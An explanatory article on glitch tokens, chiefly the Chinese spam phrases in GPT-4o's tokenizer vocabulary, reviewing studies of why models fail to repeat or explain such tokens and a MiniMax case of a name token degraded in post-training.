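Subtracting the longer tokens from the total leaves about 2,260 tokens of exactly two characters, of which 139, or 6%, are in the five categories. The share of spam rises with length, from 6% to 47% to over 90%. A good explanation, from a Language Log reader, is that spammers repeat themselves a lot, and in longer phrases. BPE can build a ten-character token only if exactly the same ten characters keep recurring, which is rare in ordinary writing.

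Lao Mein's estimate of one third is too high if he meant all Chinese tokens. Single characters are rarely spam by themselves, so including them would bring the spam share below 23%. One third would be a fair guess for a list of mostly longer tokens.

None of these percentages measures how much of the text was spam. Language Log mistakenly wrote that such phrases account for 90% of the language used to train the model. Another reader objected that the 90% refers to a list of 100 tokens, and that the text used to build a tokenizer is not the text used to train a model.

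Zhang and colleagues also trained a language model to apply their labels to other vocabularies. It flagged 1.68% of the Chinese tokens with three or more characters in BLOOM, 1.00% in Qwen and 0.17% in DeepSeek-V3. The highest share outside OpenAI was 5.77%, in Llama 3 and MiniCPM, but that was only six tokens in each. The table gives zero for cl100k_base, and no other vocabulary came close to GPT-4o's share. If anything, the model flagged too many tokens, since those it flagged in DeepSeek-V3 include the phrases for "sexual disease" and "play game".

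### The same phrases, whole and in pieces

GPT-4's tokenizer splits these long phrases into several tokens, while GPT-4o's encodes each as one. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this difference for an experiment in *Problematic Tokens*. They took 166 Chinese tokens from o200k_base, 20 of each length from two to nine characters, four of ten characters and two of eleven. They asked both models to write a sentence with each phrase, then split the phrases into ordinary words with jieba, a program for dividing Chinese text, and asked again. Human raters scored each sentence from 0 (unrelated to the phrase) to 5 (correct, with the phrase fully used) without knowing which model had written it.

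| Result | GPT-4, whole phrase | GPT-4, split | GPT-4o, whole phrase | GPT-4o, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence contained the phrase or its parts | 80.7% | 91.0% | 45.2% | 83.7% |
| Score of 5 | 75.9% | 75.3% | 41.6% | 74.1% |
| Score of 0 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 34.9% | 0.6% |

For 微信公众号天天中彩票 ("WeChat official account: win the lottery every day", ID 181081), GPT-4 wrote about joining a lottery through a WeChat account. GPT-4o wrote that "we" had learned today how to use new vocabulary to express ourselves, and this response scored 0. GPT-4o did about as well as GPT-4 on short tokens but worse on tokens of about six characters or more.

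The two models differ in much more than their vocabularies, so the gap between them could have other causes. The comparison within GPT-4o is more convincing. GPT-4o failed completely on about a third of the phrases when it received them as single tokens, but on almost none when the words were separated. Separating the words barely changed GPT-4's ratings, so it did not simply make the task easier. GPT-4o had evidently learned the words but not the long tokens that contain them.

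Yang and colleagues sampled tokens of every length equally, so the rare long tokens, most of which concerned gaming or pornography, had far more weight in the sample than in the vocabulary. The failure rate therefore does not apply to GPT-4o's Chinese in general.

In another test, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain and translate each token five times at temperature 0, and GPT-4 judged the answers. About half of the explanations (51%) and translations (47%) were correct, but around 70% were consistent, so GPT-4o sometimes gave the same wrong meaning repeatedly. They also had GPT-4 rank the sentences for privacy and security, and GPT-4o's sentences from whole tokens came first 60% of the time. They suspected that these sentences seemed safe because the model had missed the subject.

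Zhang and colleagues ran a simpler test with more models, asking each to repeat and explain both spam tokens and normal Chinese tokens from o200k_base. GPT-4 Turbo, which uses cl100k_base, repeated all of them. It correctly explained 86.1% of the normal tokens and 72.2% of the spam tokens, so some of the phrases are hard to explain even for a model whose tokenizer splits them into smaller tokens. GPT-4o's accuracy fell three times as much, from 88.0% to 43.7%, and it repeated only 54.2% of the spam tokens.

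### Estimating the amount of spam from token IDs

Lao Mein used gaps between IDs to judge whether a fragment occurred outside a longer token. Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate from a token's ID how often it occurred in the text. They started from Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency in natural language is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the first. Since IDs roughly follow the order of frequency, an ID can stand in for a rank.

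They built BPE vocabularies from public collections of text, including the Pile and C4, and counted every token. On a plot of frequency against ID, with both on logarithmic scales, the points form a broad band. Zhang and colleagues fitted straight lines to its upper edge, its middle and its lower edge. Each line corresponds to a formula

F(i) = eᵃ · iᵇ

where F(i) is the estimated frequency of the token with ID i, and a and b are the fitted numbers, with b negative because later tokens are rarer. To estimate how much of the Chinese text belongs to a category, they multiplied each token's middle estimate by its length in bytes, added up the results for the category, and divided by the same sum for all Chinese tokens.

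To check the method, they added a collection of Chinese web pages to each of four public datasets and tested whether lines fitted to one dataset worked for another. Lines fitted to the Pile enclosed the true frequencies of 99.8% of the tokens tested in C4, and lines fitted to C4 enclosed 99.7% in the Pile. Some pairings with a third dataset, Dolma, enclosed only 60% to 69%. The band between the lines is wide, so the high scores are less impressive than they look.

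A better test used mC4, a multilingual dataset. The method estimated that 3.13% of the dataset's Chinese text was polluted. The true figure was 2.14%, based on a count with each token checked by hand. The estimate was therefore the right order of magnitude but about 46% too high. The estimates for individual categories were less reliable.

For GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues chose the Chinese name of a Japanese pornographic actress, token 185946. Three fragments of the name are also tokens and seem to occur only in it, so they had four IDs to compare. From the name's ID, they estimated that it made up 0.000085% of the text. They then measured what share of a typical page containing the name is the name itself, and concluded that such pages made up about 0.5% of the text. When they mixed such pages into the Pile at 0.5% and built a new vocabulary, the name got ID 181497, close to the real one.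 The fragments' IDs were also close, and other proportions fitted clearly worse.

The 0.5% covers only pages related to one name, not all Chinese spam. It is unclear what the figure is a percentage of. Zhang and colleagues describe it in one place as a share of GPT-4o's Chinese data, and their formula divides by Chinese tokens, but in the test with the Pile the percentage was of a mostly English collection. Most importantly, the token IDs reflect only the text used to build the vocabulary, not GPT-4o's training data.

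Zhang and colleagues also report that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as 您好, a polite "hello" (ID 188633). Their formula doesn't support this. The two IDs differ by only 1.4%, so the estimated counts must be nearly equal. Almost all of the reported difference comes from weighting by bytes, since the name has five characters and the greeting two. It is still remarkable that the name is about as common as the greeting.

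OpenAI kept the vocabulary for its later models. Zhang and colleagues note that the open model gpt-oss has the same tokens, although a third-party library, *tiktoken 3.3.0*, lists it separately under o200k_harmony, a variant named after the model's chat format. Later models still often failed to repeat the spam tokens. GPT-4.1 could repeat 51.7% of them, slightly fewer than GPT-4o, and o4-mini could repeat only 36.8%.

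## Why a model fails on a token in its own vocabulary

A model needs a token's embedding to read the token and the token's score to write it. At every step, training raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the rest, so the score of a token that never comes next only falls. A model may therefore misread a token, or understand it but be unable to write it. A failed repeat test doesn't show which of these happened.

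Rumbelow and Watkins proposed in 2023 that the strings were in the text used to build the vocabulary but mostly missing from the training text. This would account for both failures. In September 2024, commenters on Lao Mein's shortform page discussed whether it also explained the Chinese spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary.

### Spam removed before training

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, saw two possibilities for the spam tokens in OpenAI's vocabulary. Either they never occurred in the training data and were wasting space, or OpenAI had trained its model on a lot of pornographic spam. He favoured the first. He thought OpenAI had built the vocabulary from uncleaned text, cleaned the text before training, and never checked the list of tokens. In a reply to Lao Mein, he guessed that the researchers were "just lazy and careless" about this part of the work.

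Gwern's main evidence came from memorized text. Language models memorize some of their training data, and researchers had managed to make GPT-4 reproduce parts of it. Gwern expected that much more of the spam would have turned up if it had stayed in the training data. He also gave an example of how carelessly the industry treats data. He quoted a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had ordered 27,000 questions and answers from the data company Scale AI and found that many answers began with "as an AI language model". Contractors had copied them from ChatGPT. The story makes the carelessness believable, but it isn't about OpenAI.

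Lao Mein replied that the paper on memorized text dated from November 2023, six months before GPT-4o, and that the older GPT-4 had fairly normal Chinese tokens. Gwern answered that people must have kept studying the newer model, and he had seen no reports of spam. Lao Mein asked who these people would be. He said that Chinese research was isolated, that access to GPT-4 was restricted, and that he had seen no one on Chinese forums looking into the question.

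Lao Mein is right about the dates. Gwern's answer is an argument from silence, so it would be convincing only if many people had been looking for Chinese spam in GPT-4o's output.

Better evidence came in 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss, which shares GPT-4o's vocabulary and whose embeddings anyone can inspect. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025), Lennart Finke measured the length of every embedding. About 936 had lengths of only around 2. These belonged to reserved tokens that stand for no text, one strange sequence of bytes, and a few single bytes, most of which can't occur in valid text. As Land and Bartolo reasoned, training shrinks the embeddings of tokens that never occur.

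The Chinese spam tokens were not in this group. Some had embeddings about 200 long, among the longest of any non-English tokens. A commenter objected that an embedding's length depends on many things, and that the argument about shrinking makes assumptions about how OpenAI trained the model. That is a good reason not to infer much from the long embeddings, which Finke couldn't explain. The contrast with the reserved tokens is harder to dismiss, because training should have shrunk both groups alike if the spam tokens had also never occurred.

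Finke then took 50 Chinese tokens with especially long embeddings and asked several models, four times each, to translate them and name the language. Claude 4, which has a different vocabulary, always answered correctly, so the phrases were not too obscure. GPT-5 was right all four times on 18 of the 49 tokens in his results and wrong all four times on 19. The first group must have appeared in GPT-5's training data. The second may have been absent, as Finke concluded, or too rare for the model to learn.

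The models were more likely to recognize tokens that had many search results on GitHub, with a rank correlation of 0.448 (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). Some of the GitHub pages were spam, and others were lists of phrases for websites to block. This suggests a milder version of Gwern's explanation, in which OpenAI removed most of the spam pages but the phrases survived in places a spam filter would miss. Finke cautioned that phrases with many results on GitHub may simply be common everywhere. But a reader of *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, the post in which Rumbelow and Watkins announced their discovery, had earlier found " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and several other glitchy usernames together in a file on GitHub.

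OpenAI has said little that would settle the question. The documentation for its open model, *gpt-oss*, describes a filter for harmful content in the training data, especially dangerous biological knowledge, but doesn't mention spam or the text used to build the vocabulary.

Carelessness is a poor explanation for why the spam tokens are still in the vocabulary, though it may explain how they got there. The press wrote about them within days of GPT-4o's release. More than two years later, Willison (2026) cited an experiment in which the same input came to 44,794 tokens on each of seven models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6, so they probably share a tokenizer. OpenAI very probably learned of the problem in that time. Keeping an old vocabulary also creates another mismatch, however carefully the company cleans its data, because each new model trains on text that wasn't used to build the vocabulary.

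The repeat test of DeepSeek-V3 from January 2025 gives no evidence either way about whether a Chinese company's model has the same trouble with Chinese tokens, because the tester left them out. About half of the vocabulary looked like broken text, which the tester blamed on tokens that split Chinese characters. Removing every token with unusual characters reduced the list from 128,000 to 70,698. A commenter pointed out that most of the removed tokens decode to normal text. They looked broken because the vocabulary file writes each byte as a stand-in character, so even a dash appears as "âĢĶ". The test therefore probably skipped thousands of intact Chinese words.

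A test of DeepSeek-V3 turned up glitch tokens in other languages, mostly Cebuano and other languages of the Philippines. A few, such as "referentziak", behaved much like reserved tokens, and the tester guessed that DeepSeek had built its tokenizer from different data than it used to train the model. The model misinterpreted others. It often treated "kasarangang", Cebuano for "moderate", as "temperature" or "°C", perhaps because the word often describes the climate in Cebuano Wikipedia. The training data evidently included this token, but in too few kinds of sentences.

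### Tokens that a model learns to ignore

Lao Mein's own explanation also begins with tokens that occur in only a few settings. He argued that a string that looks out of place in ordinary English is usually a username, a divider, spam or an encoding error, and is almost no help in predicting the next word. Through a mechanism called attention, a language model predicts the next token from a weighted mix of the earlier ones, and it learns the weights in training. If a token never helps with prediction, the model should learn to give it almost no weight. The model would then act as if the token weren't there, even if the text containing it had stayed in the training data.

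To illustrate this, Lao Mein inserted glitch tokens into the sentence "Paris is the capital of", just before "capital", and let GPT-2 continue.

| Inserted string | Continuations | What GPT-2 wrote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Paris is the capital of France and has 6.5 billion people; it is the capital of the European Union and has about 3,500 |
| A run of "ÃÂ" | 2 | Paris is the capital of the largest Arab country; it is the capital of France |
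| "ⓘ" | 2 | Paris is the capital of a French province full of mines; it is the capital of "the province of France", which has a mine in Montmartre |
| "ertodd" | 3 | Paris is the capital of the world, and in two of the three answers it has to do with cryptocurrency |

Lao Mein concluded that GPT-2 mostly ignores glitch tokens that appear out of context. The symbol "ⓘ", which he associated with geology archives, had a partial effect. The token "ertodd" had more influence because it comes from cryptocurrency spam, which is written in ordinary English and is easy to predict once it starts.

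Lao Mein wrote that the failure becomes obvious when the rest of the prompt refers to the token, as in a question about the nature of "ertodd". The model can't answer without using a token it has learned to ignore. It may respond as if the token weren't there, treat random noise as information, or drift towards the subject of the pages where the token occurred. These possibilities cover much of what people had observed, including ChatGPT's tendency to leave 龍契士 out of a sentence. Lao Mein gave a separate reason for GPT-2 to ignore Japanese, which is that Japanese in English text usually has a translation right next to it.

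Nine continuations is a very small sample. The plain sentence provides some comparison, but GPT-2 gave Paris 6.5 billion people with no glitch token in the prompt, so we can't conclude much from a strange answer. Lao Mein also didn't try an ordinary word in the wrong place, such as "banana". If GPT-2 ignored that word just as readily, the result wouldn't be specific to glitch tokens. Since GPT-2 is public, he could have measured its attention to each token, but he didn't report doing so.

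Lao Mein's counts from OpenWebText are better evidence for his view. The 64-character "ÃÂ" token is common there and " practition" is very rare, yet both are glitch tokens. If OpenAI's training data resembled OpenWebText, rarity could explain why the model fails on " practition" but is unlikely to explain why it fails on the "ÃÂ" token.

Lao Mein suggested, as devil's advocate, that this behaviour might be intended. Web pages often contain useful text next to spam. If a spam phrase has its own token, the phrase mostly affects that token's embedding rather than those of ordinary words such as "free" and "watch". The idea makes sense for embeddings, but spam would still affect the rest of the model, which is shared. One could test the idea by training two small models on the same spam-filled text, one with whole-phrase tokens and one without, and comparing them on ordinary text. Neither Lao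 Mein nor Gwern did this. Gwern doubted that OpenAI was trying to "squeeze blood out of the stone of Chinese spam".

In *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, Lao Mein said his next post would show why OpenAI was unlikely to have excluded most glitch tokens from the training data, and how such tokens improve a model. That post seems never to have appeared. He published the catalogue a day later instead, and it was still the latest post on his profile in April 2025. About a year after the catalogue appeared, the reference entry by Raemon and CronoDAS listed only his two posts from September 2024.

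His published evidence is mixed. He inferred that the text full of "@#&" had been used for the tokenizer and then left out of the training data, a kind of removal he considered unlikely for most tokens. Yet that text is in OpenWebText. If he was right, a string can be common in OpenWebText and missing from GPT-2's training data, which makes the count for "ÃÂ" much weaker evidence. OpenWebText's creators gathered the pages themselves, so we can't tell from their collection what OpenAI removed.

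### A name lost in post-training

In pretraining, a chat model learns to predict a huge amount of text. It then learns how to answer questions and follow instructions in post-training, which uses a much smaller set of examples. Gwern and Lao Mein argued about what was in the pretraining text, but a model can also learn a token in pretraining and lose the ability to use it during post-training.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, documented such a case in 2026. Users had noticed that its M2 models couldn't output the name of Ma Jiaqi (马嘉祺), the leader of the boy band Teens in Times, though they could identify his group and when he debuted. The tokenizer splits his name into the surname 马 (ID 4143) and the given name 嘉祺 (ID 190467), and the models failed on the second token.

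MiniMax first suspected that it had used a different tokenizer in pretraining, one that split 嘉祺 into two characters, so that the combined token had never been trained. Three checks ruled this out:

- The token's embedding had a normal length after pretraining.
- Its nearest neighbours among the embeddings were mostly parts of other Chinese celebrities' names, such as 亚轩 and 千玺, along with the separate characters 嘉 and 祺. An untrained token would have had no reason to be near them.
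- Given two example questions about other pop groups and then asked who led Teens in Times, the pretrained model answered "Ma Jiaqi". The post-trained model still avoided the name.

The post-training data contained fewer than five examples with 嘉祺. MiniMax compared the model before and after post-training and found that the token's embedding had hardly changed. The model uses a separate row of numbers to compute each token's score for output, and the row for 嘉祺 had changed more than almost any other. Its neighbours had been mostly names, but now included markers for calling software tools and scraps of badly encoded text. The model could no longer write the token, although it could still read it because the embedding was intact.

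Many other tokens had also drifted. MiniMax measured the change by cosine similarity, which is 1 if a row still points in the same direction and 0 if the old and new directions are at right angles. Of about 200,000 tokens, 9,805 had fallen below 0.95. Japanese had the largest share below that level, at 29.7% of its tokens, compared with 3.9% for Chinese. But the 20 tokens whose rows had moved furthest included two Chinese spam phrases, 传奇私服 (unofficial servers for the game *Legend*) and 无痛人流 ("painless abortion"). When MiniMax asked the model to repeat the second phrase three times, it wrote only 人流 ("abortion").

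To fix this, MiniMax randomly divided the whole vocabulary into lists of about 8,000 tokens, shuffled them, and added about 500 conversations in which the model had to repeat a list exactly. Every token was then the correct answer at least 20 times.

| Result | Usual post-training | With repetition added |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cosine similarity of any token | 0.329 | 0.971 |
| Tokens below 0.95 | 9,805 | 0 |
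| Difficult prompts answered correctly | 4 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Answers to a Japanese question that contained Russian letters | 47% | 1% |

MiniMax's models also sometimes slipped into Russian while writing Japanese (last row), a fault that MiniMax had not connected with missing names. The same exercise almost eliminated it. The benefit for Korean is unclear, because MiniMax gives two different figures, 49% and 30%, for how often the unrepaired model mixed Chinese characters into Korean answers.

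The experiment is unusually convincing because MiniMax compared the same model before and after post-training, then prevented the damage by changing only the data. Other repairs are less informative about the cause. For example, Fan, Li and Li correct a finished model's handling of glitch tokens by adding small branches to selected layers, which can work whatever caused the fault.

OpenAI's models show some signs of the same loss. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". It had understood roughly what the token meant but couldn't write it. But GPT-4o also has trouble understanding its spam tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it correctly explained far fewer of them than GPT-4 Turbo, which receives the same phrases split into smaller tokens. MiniMax's model still understood 嘉祺 after post-training,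 so a loss in post-training can't fully explain GPT-4o's failures.

MiniMax's findings also weaken Gwern's argument from memorized text. MiniMax attributes the spam phrases in its vocabulary to web pages used in pretraining, yet its finished model couldn't write one of them on request. If something similar happened to GPT-4o, it could have trained on a lot of Chinese spam and still rarely produced any. Comparing GPT-4o before and after post-training would help settle this, but OpenAI hasn't released the earlier version.
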